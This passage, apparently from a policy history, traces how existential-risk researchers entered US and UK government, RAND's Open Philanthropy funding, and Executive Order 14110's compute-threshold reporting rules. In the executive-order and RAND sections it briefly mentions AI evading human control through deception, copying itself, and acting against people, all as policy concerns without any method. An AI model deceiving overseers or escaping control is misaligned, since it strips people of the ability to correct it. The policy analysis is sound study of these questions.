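4. The employee works for the agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. Conflict-of-interest law forbids them to take part in any matter in which their employer has a financial interest.
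5. The employee has a right to return to the old job or a similar one. If the employer lets them go in the meantime, the assignment ends immediately.

To get a certificate, a nonprofit must show that one of its main functions is offering services such as advice, research or education to governments or universities, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Federally funded research centres, several of which RAND runs, are eligible through a separate list.

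The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) described Buchanan's hiring, using records the Examiner had obtained under freedom of information law. Matheny brought him in from CSET. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. On this evidence, taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy paid for Buchanan's White House work.

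Some grounds for suspicion remained, because Matheny had hired a colleague from the think tank he founded and Buchanan could expect to return to a centre that depended on a single foundation. OPM's summary of the conflict-of-interest rule mentions the employer's financial interests but not those of the employer's donors. Buchanan told the *Washington Examiner* that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and noted that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. Adam Russell, a former IARPA manager who became chief vision officer of the US AI Safety Institute, now works at the National Science Foundation on an IPA appointment.

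These appointments are rare. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit by Congress's watchdog, covered the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration from 2016 to 2020. People on loan made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at the offices it examined. But a handful of people can matter a lot in a White House team of a few dozen, and nobody knows how many AI advisers arrived this way. The auditors found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lacked complete data on who was using the programme and recommended that it collect this data, but OPM disagreed.

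### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Remco Zwetsloot, who wrote about structural risk with GovAI's Allan Dafoe in 2019, co-founded it and became its executive director. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Horizon's founders began as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they had their own legal entity that could pay salaries.

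Horizon chooses and trains the fellows, who then work in a host office. Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not direct them to particular congressional offices. Horizon, a donor-funded nonprofit, pays their salaries, so the office gets an expert for free. The two sides can agree to extend the fellowship for another year. Buchanan's appointment differed mainly in its funding, because the government reimbursed Georgetown for him.

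By October 2023 more than a dozen fellows were in place. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, each had one. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, on two congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET.

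Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen candidates for existing worries about extinction. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The programme probably advertised to people with those interests without requiring applicants to have them.

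Some fellows did little work on AI. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity and, according to a spokesperson, had limited involvement in AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories and research, and later got a permanent job with the committee. But at least two fellows attended the closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy's description of the job included drafting legislation.

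Older programmes run by TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for fellows in Congress, which has long been short of staff who understand technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped government would one day employ enough experts of its own to make Horizon unnecessary.

### Paul Christiano and the US AI Safety Institute

Christiano had a stronger technical record than anyone else in this section. At OpenAI he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as their makers intend.

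In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US AI Safety Institute, were close to revolt over a plan to rush Christiano into a post there. *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile commentary in the Daily Beast, repeated the story and blamed the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, for the haste. It called Christiano a leading "doomer" who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 50%.

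The article left out a condition on that figure. A social media post it reproduces has Christiano giving a 50% chance of doom *once AI systems reach human level*. The staff's reported unease was still understandable, because a standards agency depends on its reputation for neutral measurement, and Christiano had a well-known opinion about what the measurements might eventually find. But most people with the skills to test frontier models had worked for an AI company, a safety group or, like him, both, so a candidate with neither background would have been hard to find.

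Raimondo named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024 despite the dispute. He is the clearest American case of someone moving directly from research on loss of control to a government job dealing with it. Matheny, by contrast, had entered government 15 years earlier to work on biological weapons.

### Secondments and appointments in Britain

British departments borrow outside experts through secondments, in which a university, charity or company lends an employee for a fixed period under a written agreement. The department directs the employee's work, but the employee keeps the original contract and normally returns at the end. The two organisations negotiate who pays, much as they do under the American act.

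In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that several junior researchers at the institute went on secondment to advise the government on technology policy, but does not name them. Sandberg worked there for most of its existence and admits to bias, so the history is more reliable on what the institute did than on how much difference it made.

The institute's researchers often dealt with officials without taking government jobs. At least eight gave presentations to Parliament. In 2021 eleven people, including Toby Ord, Haydn Belfield, Jess Whittlestone and Jade Leung, wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and a minister mentioned it favourably in a speech. Ord also advised the UN secretary-general's office on existential risk, which may help explain why the term appeared in *Our Common Agenda* that year.

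Leung made the most complete move from research to government. In 2017 she was in the Future of Humanity Institute's new governance team, and she later co-wrote its proposal for a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share extreme profits. She then worked at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

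Whittlestone instead led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that advises the government from outside and published *Future Proof*. Two others came from Cambridge University. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety, helped the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Safety Institute, plan its research in 2023. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral researcher, was a policy adviser to the technology secretary. Ministers wanted these two for their expertise in machine learning, and neither had to go through a think tank to offer it.

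### From government to AI companies

Since 2024 some of the American officials have moved to the companies whose technology they dealt with in government. By February 2026 Chhabra was head of national security policy at Anthropic and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). Buchanan took a post at Johns Hopkins University instead of returning to Georgetown, and AlterNet reports that he also advises Anthropic.

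Chhabra works on much the same subject at Anthropic as he did in government. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* previewed his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, in which he stressed the importance of advanced chips in the competition with China. He also criticized the Biden administration, whose policy on the subject he had coordinated for four years, for not acting decisively or quickly enough.

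## How did RAND come to work on existential risk from AI?

RAND took up existential risk from AI mainly because Matheny, its president from July 2022, cared about it and soon had money to spend on it. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $26 million in 2023 and let Matheny decide how to use it. Not all of RAND's researchers shared his view of the risk, and some staff disliked Open Philanthropy's links to effective altruism.

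### The Cold War precedent

RAND had worked on the possible end of civilisation before. In the 1950s it studied how the United States might deter or survive a nuclear war. Some staff turned down a pension because they expected to die in a nuclear blast before they retired, Matheny told Schneider in 2023.

There had never been a war between nuclear powers to learn from, so RAND's researchers had to find other ways of thinking about one. One was the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately and anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Because the answers are anonymous, a general's guess carries no more weight than a junior analyst's, and nobody has to back down in public. RAND also ran war games. Andrew Marshall, the former RAND strategist who first invited Matheny to Washington, told him that the games mattered more than RAND's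 famous work on game theory and deterrence, because they made officials notice that their assumptions were unrealistic.

RAND's research on "decision-making under deep uncertainty" belongs to the same tradition. Researchers use this approach when nobody can give trustworthy probabilities, to find decisions that turn out reasonably well across many possible futures.

The precedent flatters RAND a little. Matheny had been reading staff memos from RAND's early decades and found that many people there thought their analysis hardly mattered. Nuclear weapons also already existed when RAND began studying them, and the government that owned them paid for the research. By contrast, an AI that could escape human control was still hypothetical in 2022, and a private foundation paid for much of RAND's early work on the subject. RAND still likes the comparison, and in August 2026 Matan Chorev, who runs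 its work on global risks, said in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that his division took "a lot of inspiration" from RAND's founding era.

### Matheny's argument from deep uncertainty

In a June 2023 interview, Matheny explained how he thought governments should handle a technology whose progress nobody could forecast. Schneider and Hauser (2023) published the interview that December as *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*.

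Many leading AI researchers had just signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and Matheny said he had never seen them so united. But he expected much more disagreement about when a catastrophe might come and what would cause it. The cause could be cyberweapons, biological weapons, disinformation or AI systems with the wrong goals. Officials may act too late if they wait for the experts to agree on a date, but they may well be wrong if they pick one themselves.

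He therefore wanted policies that would help on short and long timescales, even if nobody knew which danger was real. He suggested more safety testing, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. He also suggested investing in safety research and laboratory security, and thinking carefully before open-sourcing a model (publishing it so that anyone can copy and run it).

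Open-sourcing is the best example of this reasoning. Suppose a company has a new model that is probably harmless but might help people make a biological weapon. It can publish the model now or hold it back for six months of testing.

- If the model is harmless, publishing now is better, because outside researchers and small companies get to use it six months earlier.
- If the model is dangerous, publishing now is much worse, because copies will be on thousands of computers by the time anyone finds out, and the company cannot recall them.

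Waiting would delay publication by six months at most, while publishing now could do permanent harm. The company can still publish later if the tests go well, so it can decide to wait without knowing exactly how likely the danger is.

This works only if the tests are good enough to find the problem, no competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, and the harm is bad enough and likely enough to be worth the delay. After six months, the same argument could justify another six. Somebody eventually has to judge the odds, so the method reduces the need for forecasts but does not remove it. Matheny asked only for careful thought about releases, which is much less than a ban.

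The Obama White House had concluded from similar uncertainty in 2016 that long-term fears should have very little effect on policy. Matheny concluded instead that governments should be careful about steps they cannot reverse. The uncertainty better supports his conclusion, since a mistaken policy does less harm if it can be reversed.

Schneider, the interviewer, pointed out that Matheny had made his name by showing that one shouldn't simply defer to experts. Matheny replied that the forecasting tournament he oversaw at IARPA showed that the plain average of a large crowd's forecasts beats a group of recognised experts deliberating together, not that expertise is useless. He found the surveys on AI risk "pretty sobering". But forecasters in the tournament predicted events that would soon either happen or not, so its organisers could see who had been right. Nobody can score forecasts of human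 extinction that way, so the surveys are a reason to take the risk seriously but weak evidence for any particular probability.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts

RAND gets most of its income from contracts, in which a client pays for an answer to a question. Matheny told Schneider that the client owns the question and RAND owns the results. RAND can suggest a better question, and he thought it succeeded perhaps a third of the time. With a gift that its president can spend as he likes, RAND chooses the question too.

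Matheny decided how RAND would use every gift in this table.

| Date | Sum | What Matheny used it for | Who recommended it at Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security | Luke Muehlhauser |
| May 2023 | $10 million | Research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and training people to work on them | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
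| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new China research centre | Luke Muehlhauser |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four purposes as in October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | The Technology and Security Policy Center | Trevor Levin |

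In its notice of the first gift, Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's record at IARPA, CSET and the White House as a reason for making it. The foundation was acting largely on its confidence in him. It filed all the gifts except the biosecurity one under potential risks from advanced AI, although the October 2023 gift also paid for research on China.

The table is incomplete. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of US tax filings, lists nine payments from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024 totalling $39.3 million, including one of $5 million in 2024 that is not in the table. Longterm Wiki (2026) records another $10 million over three years from September 2025 for Canary, a RAND project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

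Published totals for 2023 differ because people counted different gifts. Politico reported "more than $15 million", in a line that the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reproduced. Senator Ted Cruz put the total at $16 million, the sum of the April and October gifts, in a letter to Matheny on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) website. The Daily Beast reported $25 million, which is roughly the total with the biosecurity gift included. The tax filings also list a smaller payment of $666,667, which brings the total to about $26.7 million. Open Philanthropy later reported the biosecurity gift as $14 million, probably because it had added to the original $10 million.

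$16 million is the best of these figures for AI alone, but it is still too high because some of the October money went to the China centre and the graduate school.

### How much money was that for RAND?

RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report total revenue of $501.7 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. The $26 million that Open Philanthropy gave in calendar 2023 equals about 5% of that, though the comparison is approximate because the October gift came just after the fiscal year ended. US federal agencies supplied 88% of RAND's American contract and grant revenue. RAND therefore does not depend on Open Philanthropy for its survival.

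But gifts had become much more important to RAND. Contributions of all kinds rose from $14.8 million in fiscal 2022 to $74.6 million in fiscal 2023, while income from contracts and grants rose by only $14 million. Open Philanthropy's April and May gifts made up about a fifth of the 2023 contributions, so most of the new gift money came from other donors. Some of the growth was also unrelated to Matheny. RAND had begun a $400 million fundraising campaign in March 2020, more than two years before he arrived, and had raised over $311 million of it by May 2023 (RAND 2023). The campaign's priorities included climate, energy and inequality as well as governing technology.

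Contributions fell to $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 and reached $96.7 million in 2025, when RAND had total revenue of $555.7 million.

The foundation's money could do more than the 5% figure suggests. Most of RAND's budget paid for work on questions its clients had already chosen, so a few million dollars not tied to a client could start a programme. Matheny said, for example, that RAND could get government money to analyse China's military, but much less to study how China's bureaucracy makes decisions, which he thought just as important.

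### What RAND built

The training programme was a fellowship in technology and security policy. Fellows could spend about 80% of their time on subjects they chose and the rest on analysis for policymakers, which could mean working with an assistant secretary of defence. Early-career researchers rarely get both that much freedom and such access to policymakers.

Jeff Alstott, who had followed Matheny from the White House, directed the Technology and Security Policy Center. RAND later combined its work on AI and other large risks in a division called Global and Emerging Risks. Its first director was Jim Mitre, who had spent over a decade at the Pentagon and served as executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, according to the Berkman Klein Center. RAND made Mitre its chief research officer in January 2026. Chorev, who had been second in command of the State Department's policy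 planning staff, took over the division in March.

RAND (2026) describes the division's subject as "consequential challenges to civilization and global security", including AI, biotechnology, climate change and competition between states. Two of the division's centres focus on AI. Sella Nevo directs the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which is probably the successor to Alstott's centre, and Joel Predd directs the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. Jude Blanchette runs the China Research Center, and Miranda Priebe runs a centre on American grand strategy. The division also has an initiative on forecasting, an old interest of Matheny's.

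RAND thanks about 20 donors for supporting the division. They include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, who helped found two early existential risk groups. Longview, Founders Pledge and Effektiv Spenden, which also have roots in effective altruism, are on the list, but so are the Pew Charitable Trusts.

RAND does not use the word "existential" when it describes the division. In September 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that existential threat was "not the lens" for its work on AI. The article, *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, presented Matheny as a possible obstacle to President Trump's AI plans, so RAND had a good reason to play the subject down. Still, the statement fits much of what the division does, since it would study competition with China and biological weapons even if nobody there worried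 about AI wiping out humanity.

### Five researchers, three answers

In March 2024 RAND published a discussion in which five of its researchers said whether AI posed an existential risk. Two said yes, two said no and one was unsure.

| Researcher | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Boudreaux | Yes | People might survive but lose meaningful activity and their connection to one another, which would permanently damage humanity's potential |
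| Jeff Alstott | Yes | He gave none with his answer, but had earlier named AI-assisted biological weapons and, eventually, AI systems "running off and doing bad things" |
| Jonathan Welburn | No | AI could do harm that lasts for generations, but humanity could recover |
| Nidhi Kalra | No | Humans are an extremely resilient species, with millions of years behind them |
| Edward Geist | Unsure | It is hard to tell which dangers are existential, even with nuclear weapons |

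Much of this disagreement is about what counts as existential. Boudreaux's scenario requires neither superintelligence nor deaths, so it would not meet Congress's definition, which covers only extinction. Welburn feared a world in which the owners of the new technology held all the wealth and made all the decisions, but he still answered no because he thought people could eventually undo it. Alstott was the only one of the five to bring up AI systems acting against people on their own.

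Kalra's reason, that early humans survived ice ages and diseases, is the weakest. None of those humans faced a technology that could plan against them, so their survival is poor evidence about this danger. Kalra's stronger point was that climate change, nuclear war and inequality are already serious, and that AI is "gas on the fire".

Geist, a nuclear strategist, compared AI with the hydrogen bomb. Today's nuclear arsenals probably could not kill everyone, though most people would call the bomb an existential risk. A country determined to build an arsenal that would kill everyone probably could. By analogy, whether AI is an existential risk may depend on what people decide to build, so a yes-or-no answer about the technology in general is less useful.

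They had less trouble suggesting policies. Kalra wanted society not to rush AI into critical infrastructure, and Boudreaux wanted outsiders to be able to check AI companies' claims. Neither proposal depends on the answer to the question about existential risk. The views of five people at one event are weak evidence of what RAND's staff of about 2,000 thought.

### Staff concern about effective altruism

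The dispute inside RAND became public in December 2023, when Politico reported on RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Politico's reporter, Brendan Bordelon, had obtained a recording of employees expressing concern about RAND's AI work at a staff meeting. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon about it in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Some employees worried that RAND was being used to put effective altruist ideas into policy. CryptoRank's summary of Politico's report mentions one employee who raised the matter at an all-hands meeting that October.

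The concern was real, but its extent is unclear. Schreckinger wrote of a "wave" of concern but did not say how many people were involved. RAND's position was that Open Philanthropy's money did not affect the substance of its recommendations.

That does not fully answer the complaint, because a donor can change what a think tank studies without influencing its conclusions. Bordelon said the foundation often attached few conditions beyond the area it wanted studied, and that its spending made people in Washington reluctant to criticise the focus on existential risk. At RAND, the foundation left even the choice of subject to Matheny, but it knew what he cared about when it gave him the money.

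The money may have made people at RAND afraid to disagree, but Welburn and Kalra still did, in answers RAND published three months after Politico's report. Kalra now directs a centre in Global and Emerging Risks.

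## What did the US government do in 2023 and 2024, and what was RAND's part?

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used a Cold War law to make companies tell the government about their most powerful AI models. RAND helped with the order, but RAND, Politico and Senator Ted Cruz have given different accounts of how much it helped. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and federal policy now relies mainly on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily.

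### Hearings, promises and closed forums

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for regulation when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by discussing jobs, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, said that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear.

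Companies disagreed about licensing. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

The subcommittee heard much more direct warnings of catastrophic risk on 25 July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell spoke about systems that people might be unable to control. In September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing law, which Congress did not pass.

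On 21 July 2023, at the White House's request, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to let inside and outside experts test new models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's permission. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and included no penalties for breaking them.

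Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI between September and December 2023. The eighth, on 6 December, was about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Its guests included Malo Bourgon, who ran MIRI, and Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction are overblown. This forum cannot have influenced Biden's executive order, which he had signed five weeks earlier.

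The forums put extinction on the Senate's agenda, but they produced more support for spending than for controls. Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024. They backed $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research, the sum the National Security Commission on AI had asked for in 2021, and left committees to consider when the government should require tests before a model's release.

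### What the executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It dealt with discrimination, privacy, jobs and immigration as well as safety. Most of the measures relevant to catastrophic risk are in section 4.

Section 4 applies to "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The first two are forms of misuse. Section 4 does not mention extinction or existential risk, but the third example is close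 to loss of control, which the White House in 2016 had thought too remote to affect policy.

Nobody can be sure before training a model what it will be able to do, so the White House set numerical thresholds for the Commerce Department to use until the department wrote better ones. The thresholds are measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

- A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations.
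- A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, counted above 10^23 operations, a thousand times fewer.
- A computing cluster counted if it sat in one data centre, had very fast connections between its machines, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

Companies that were developing a model above the threshold, or intended to, had to report three kinds of information on a continuing basis:

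1. What training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers.
2. Who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them.
3. How the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

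These rules let officials demand information, but not much else. A company had to hand over the results of its tests, but section 4 did not require it to run any. Section 4 also did not let officials delay a release because of bad results, even if a company reported that its model was excellent at designing viruses.

Section 4 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Officials were to study how AI might help people make biological and other weapons, and recommend ways to regulate models that might do so. The Department of Energy was to build tests for capabilities slightly beyond those of existing systems. The Commerce Department was to consult the public on models with freely available weights.

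On biology, White House science officials had to write a framework under which companies that sell synthetic DNA would check what their customers ordered and who they were. The framework was voluntary for sellers, but federal agencies that funded life science research would have to require their grantees to buy from companies that followed it.

### How long would a cluster need to reach the threshold?

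In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated how much computing the threshold represented, using Nvidia's H100, which was then the company's newest chip.

1. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second.
2. Clark assumed that a company would get 40% of this in practice, or 8 × 10^14 per second.
3. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds gives 2.88 × 10^18 operations per hour.
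4. Dividing 10^26 by that number gives about 34.7 million chip-hours.
5. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 3,470 hours, or 145 days.

The same run would take 29 days with 50,000 chips and about two weeks with 100,000. It would cost $69 million at $2 per chip-hour, an estimate Clark raised to $104 million to allow for bugs and failed runs. Training at higher precision, as many companies still did, would take roughly twice as long.

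The threshold for clusters fits this calculation. Fifty thousand H100s have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, so a cluster just big enough to report could train a reportable model in about a month. The biological threshold was much easier to reach. On Clark's assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach it in 35 hours for about $69,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

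Counting operations is useful because a company can estimate the number before training starts. But the count is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. A company could also avoid reporting by stopping just below the threshold. The order sensibly told the Commerce Department to keep updating the thresholds, because any fixed number would have become a worse guide over time.

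### Collecting the reports

The White House relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to make sure American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

Under the proposed rule, companies that planned a training run or cluster above the thresholds in the next six months would have to notify the department every quarter. The department would then send questions, which the companies would have to answer within 30 days. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep confirming this for seven more quarters. The department estimated that complying would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year.

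The department had to present the rule, a safety measure, partly as a survey of military supply, because that was the power Congress had given it. Its first reason for wanting the information was that arms makers and other defence suppliers needed access to good AI models. It then argued that the models had to be reliable and hard to hack. Its last reason was the danger that terrorists or hostile states would use them to develop weapons.

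The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that "all or virtually all" models then in use had been trained with less computation than the model threshold. The rule would therefore have placed little burden on companies in 2024. Its main purpose was to have a reporting system ready before much larger models arrived. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

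### The AI Safety Institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. In her speech she argued for a broader meaning of "existential", asking whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. By that definition the word covers almost any serious harm, so officials' use of it is weak evidence that they were concerned about extinction.

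The institute was part of NIST and was supposed to develop tests and guidelines for advanced models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that it had $10 million and about a dozen staff by October 2024, and puts the funding of its British counterpart at about £100 million. Neither institute had the power to regulate. Some critics thought such institutes neglected bias and fairness, others that they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, and others that they were too close to the companies they tested.

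The American institute had no legal powers, so it depended on companies' cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. It then tested new models from both companies with the British institute. This let the government's own experts examine models, whereas under the executive order they relied on what companies reported. But the agreements were voluntary, and the companies could end them.

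### A report on extinction and a memorandum on security

In November 2022, before the open letters of 2023, the State Department gave Gladstone AI, a company with four employees, a $250,000 contract to report on the risks of advanced AI. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people from government, AI companies and elsewhere. Its report, published in March 2024, warned that in the worst case advanced AI could be an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

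Gladstone addressed the dangers of people building weapons with AI and losing control of it. It wanted Congress to create an agency that would set a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model and require permission for training above a lower threshold. It also suggested that the government urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights.

The State Department commissioned the report, but the report carried a notice that it did not represent the department's views. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limit on training, and the government did not adopt it. The report is good evidence that somebody in the State Department took the risk seriously enough to pay for a study, but weak evidence that the department agreed with its conclusions.

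Section 4 of Biden's order had set a 270-day deadline for a national security memorandum on AI. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, about three months late. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested, and required it to test at least two frontier models for national security risks, if developers agreed. The tests could cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", an AI's ability to act on its own. Much of the memorandum, however, was about helping the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI faster.

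### What RAND asked for

RAND researchers argued for controls well before the order. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott proposed licensing advanced AI in order to "constrain the proliferation" of such systems. Matheny also recommended licensing that year, to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*.

Alstott made a more detailed case on 19 September in his testimony to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). The other two witnesses were Gregory Allen and Dewey Murdick, the head of CSET (U.S. Senate, 2023). Two of the three witnesses worked at think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded.

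Alstott told the senators that AI models could already help terrorists and other non-state groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics, and that without safeguards a lone attacker would eventually be able to kill millions. He cited no study for this in his written statement. He argued that the government could not get a powerful model back once somebody published it, so oversight had to begin earlier, with the chips and the training. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

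He made six recommendations. Cruz later wrote that Biden's order captured all of them, which a comparison with section 4 does not bear out.

| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters, for example with over 10,000 advanced chips, report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone doing a very large computation | Required reports, but only from clusters about five times as large (if the chips are H100s). Planned identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and set no security standard for clusters | Partial |
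| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must protect them from theft and leaks | Used the same number, but required companies only to describe their protections | Partial |
| Independent assessors examine these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones can be held back | Required companies to report their own test results. No independent assessment and no power to hold a model back | Weak |
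| Companies and government get a "safe harbor" in which to share safety problems | No such protection | None |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of machines that make it must check their customers | Called for a framework that included customer checks, enforced through research funding | Partial |
| Sellers must screen all synthetic DNA above a certain length, for example 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | Called for screening standards, again enforced through research funding, but set no length | Partial |

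The order contains weaker counterparts to five of the six measures Alstott wanted. It omits the sixth, the safe harbour. The Commerce Department promised to keep companies' reports confidential, but that does not protect a company that tells its competitors about a dangerous flaw.

The order was weaker than Alstott's proposals partly for legal reasons. Alstott was speaking to Congress, which can create new duties, while Biden had to work with existing laws. The Defense Production Act let him demand reports, but using it to stop a company from releasing a chatbot would have been much harder. The White House could therefore have agreed with all of Alstott's proposals and still issued a weaker order.

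The most suggestive match is the number 10^26, which Alstott gave the Senate 41 days before Biden signed the order. The number is specific enough that coincidence is unlikely, but the match does not show who thought of it first. Alstott may have given it to the White House or heard it there, or both may have taken it from the same discussions among people who wanted a threshold just above existing models.

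### Who drafted section 4?

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had been deeply involved in the order. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised this in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024, which is on the committee's website. RAND staff have described RAND's role as smaller.

| Who | Account of RAND's role |
|---|---|
| Politico, December 2023, as Cruz cites it | Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Matheny said days before the signing that RAND had helped with the drafting |
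| RAND spokesperson, December 2023, as Cruz cites it | RAND gave initial recommendations for some provisions |
| Sella Nevo of RAND, December 2023 | His centre was not directly involved and did not know about the order |
| Cruz, September 2024 | RAND "apparently had an outsized role", and the order contains all six of Alstott's recommendations |
| RAND spokesperson, September 2025 | Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order |

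Some of the conflict disappears because these statements are about different things. Nevo spoke only for his own centre, while the others were discussing either RAND's role in general or Matheny's in particular. RAND may have helped while Matheny wrote nothing himself, in which case both his 2023 statement and the spokesperson's 2025 statement to Fox News would be true. The later statement is still an odd way to describe the president of an institute that, by his own account, had helped with the drafting.

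The real disagreement is over whether RAND supplied "substantial" drafts or "initial recommendations". Both phrases could describe the same documents, since a recommendation to the White House may contain text that officials can paste into an order. To find out, one would have to compare RAND's drafts with the signed order, but Cruz quoted none of the drafts. He asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail and to name everyone at RAND who had advised the government on the order.

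The order required companies to describe how they protected their model weights, and RAND had just published a report on that subject. Nevo pointed out to VentureBeat that weight security was already in the companies' voluntary commitments months before the report. That is a good reason to doubt that the report produced the provision. It is much weaker evidence about the influence of RAND as a whole, because Alstott and Matheny were among the report's five authors. Nevo also accepted that his centre's work may have indirectly influenced other parts of the order.

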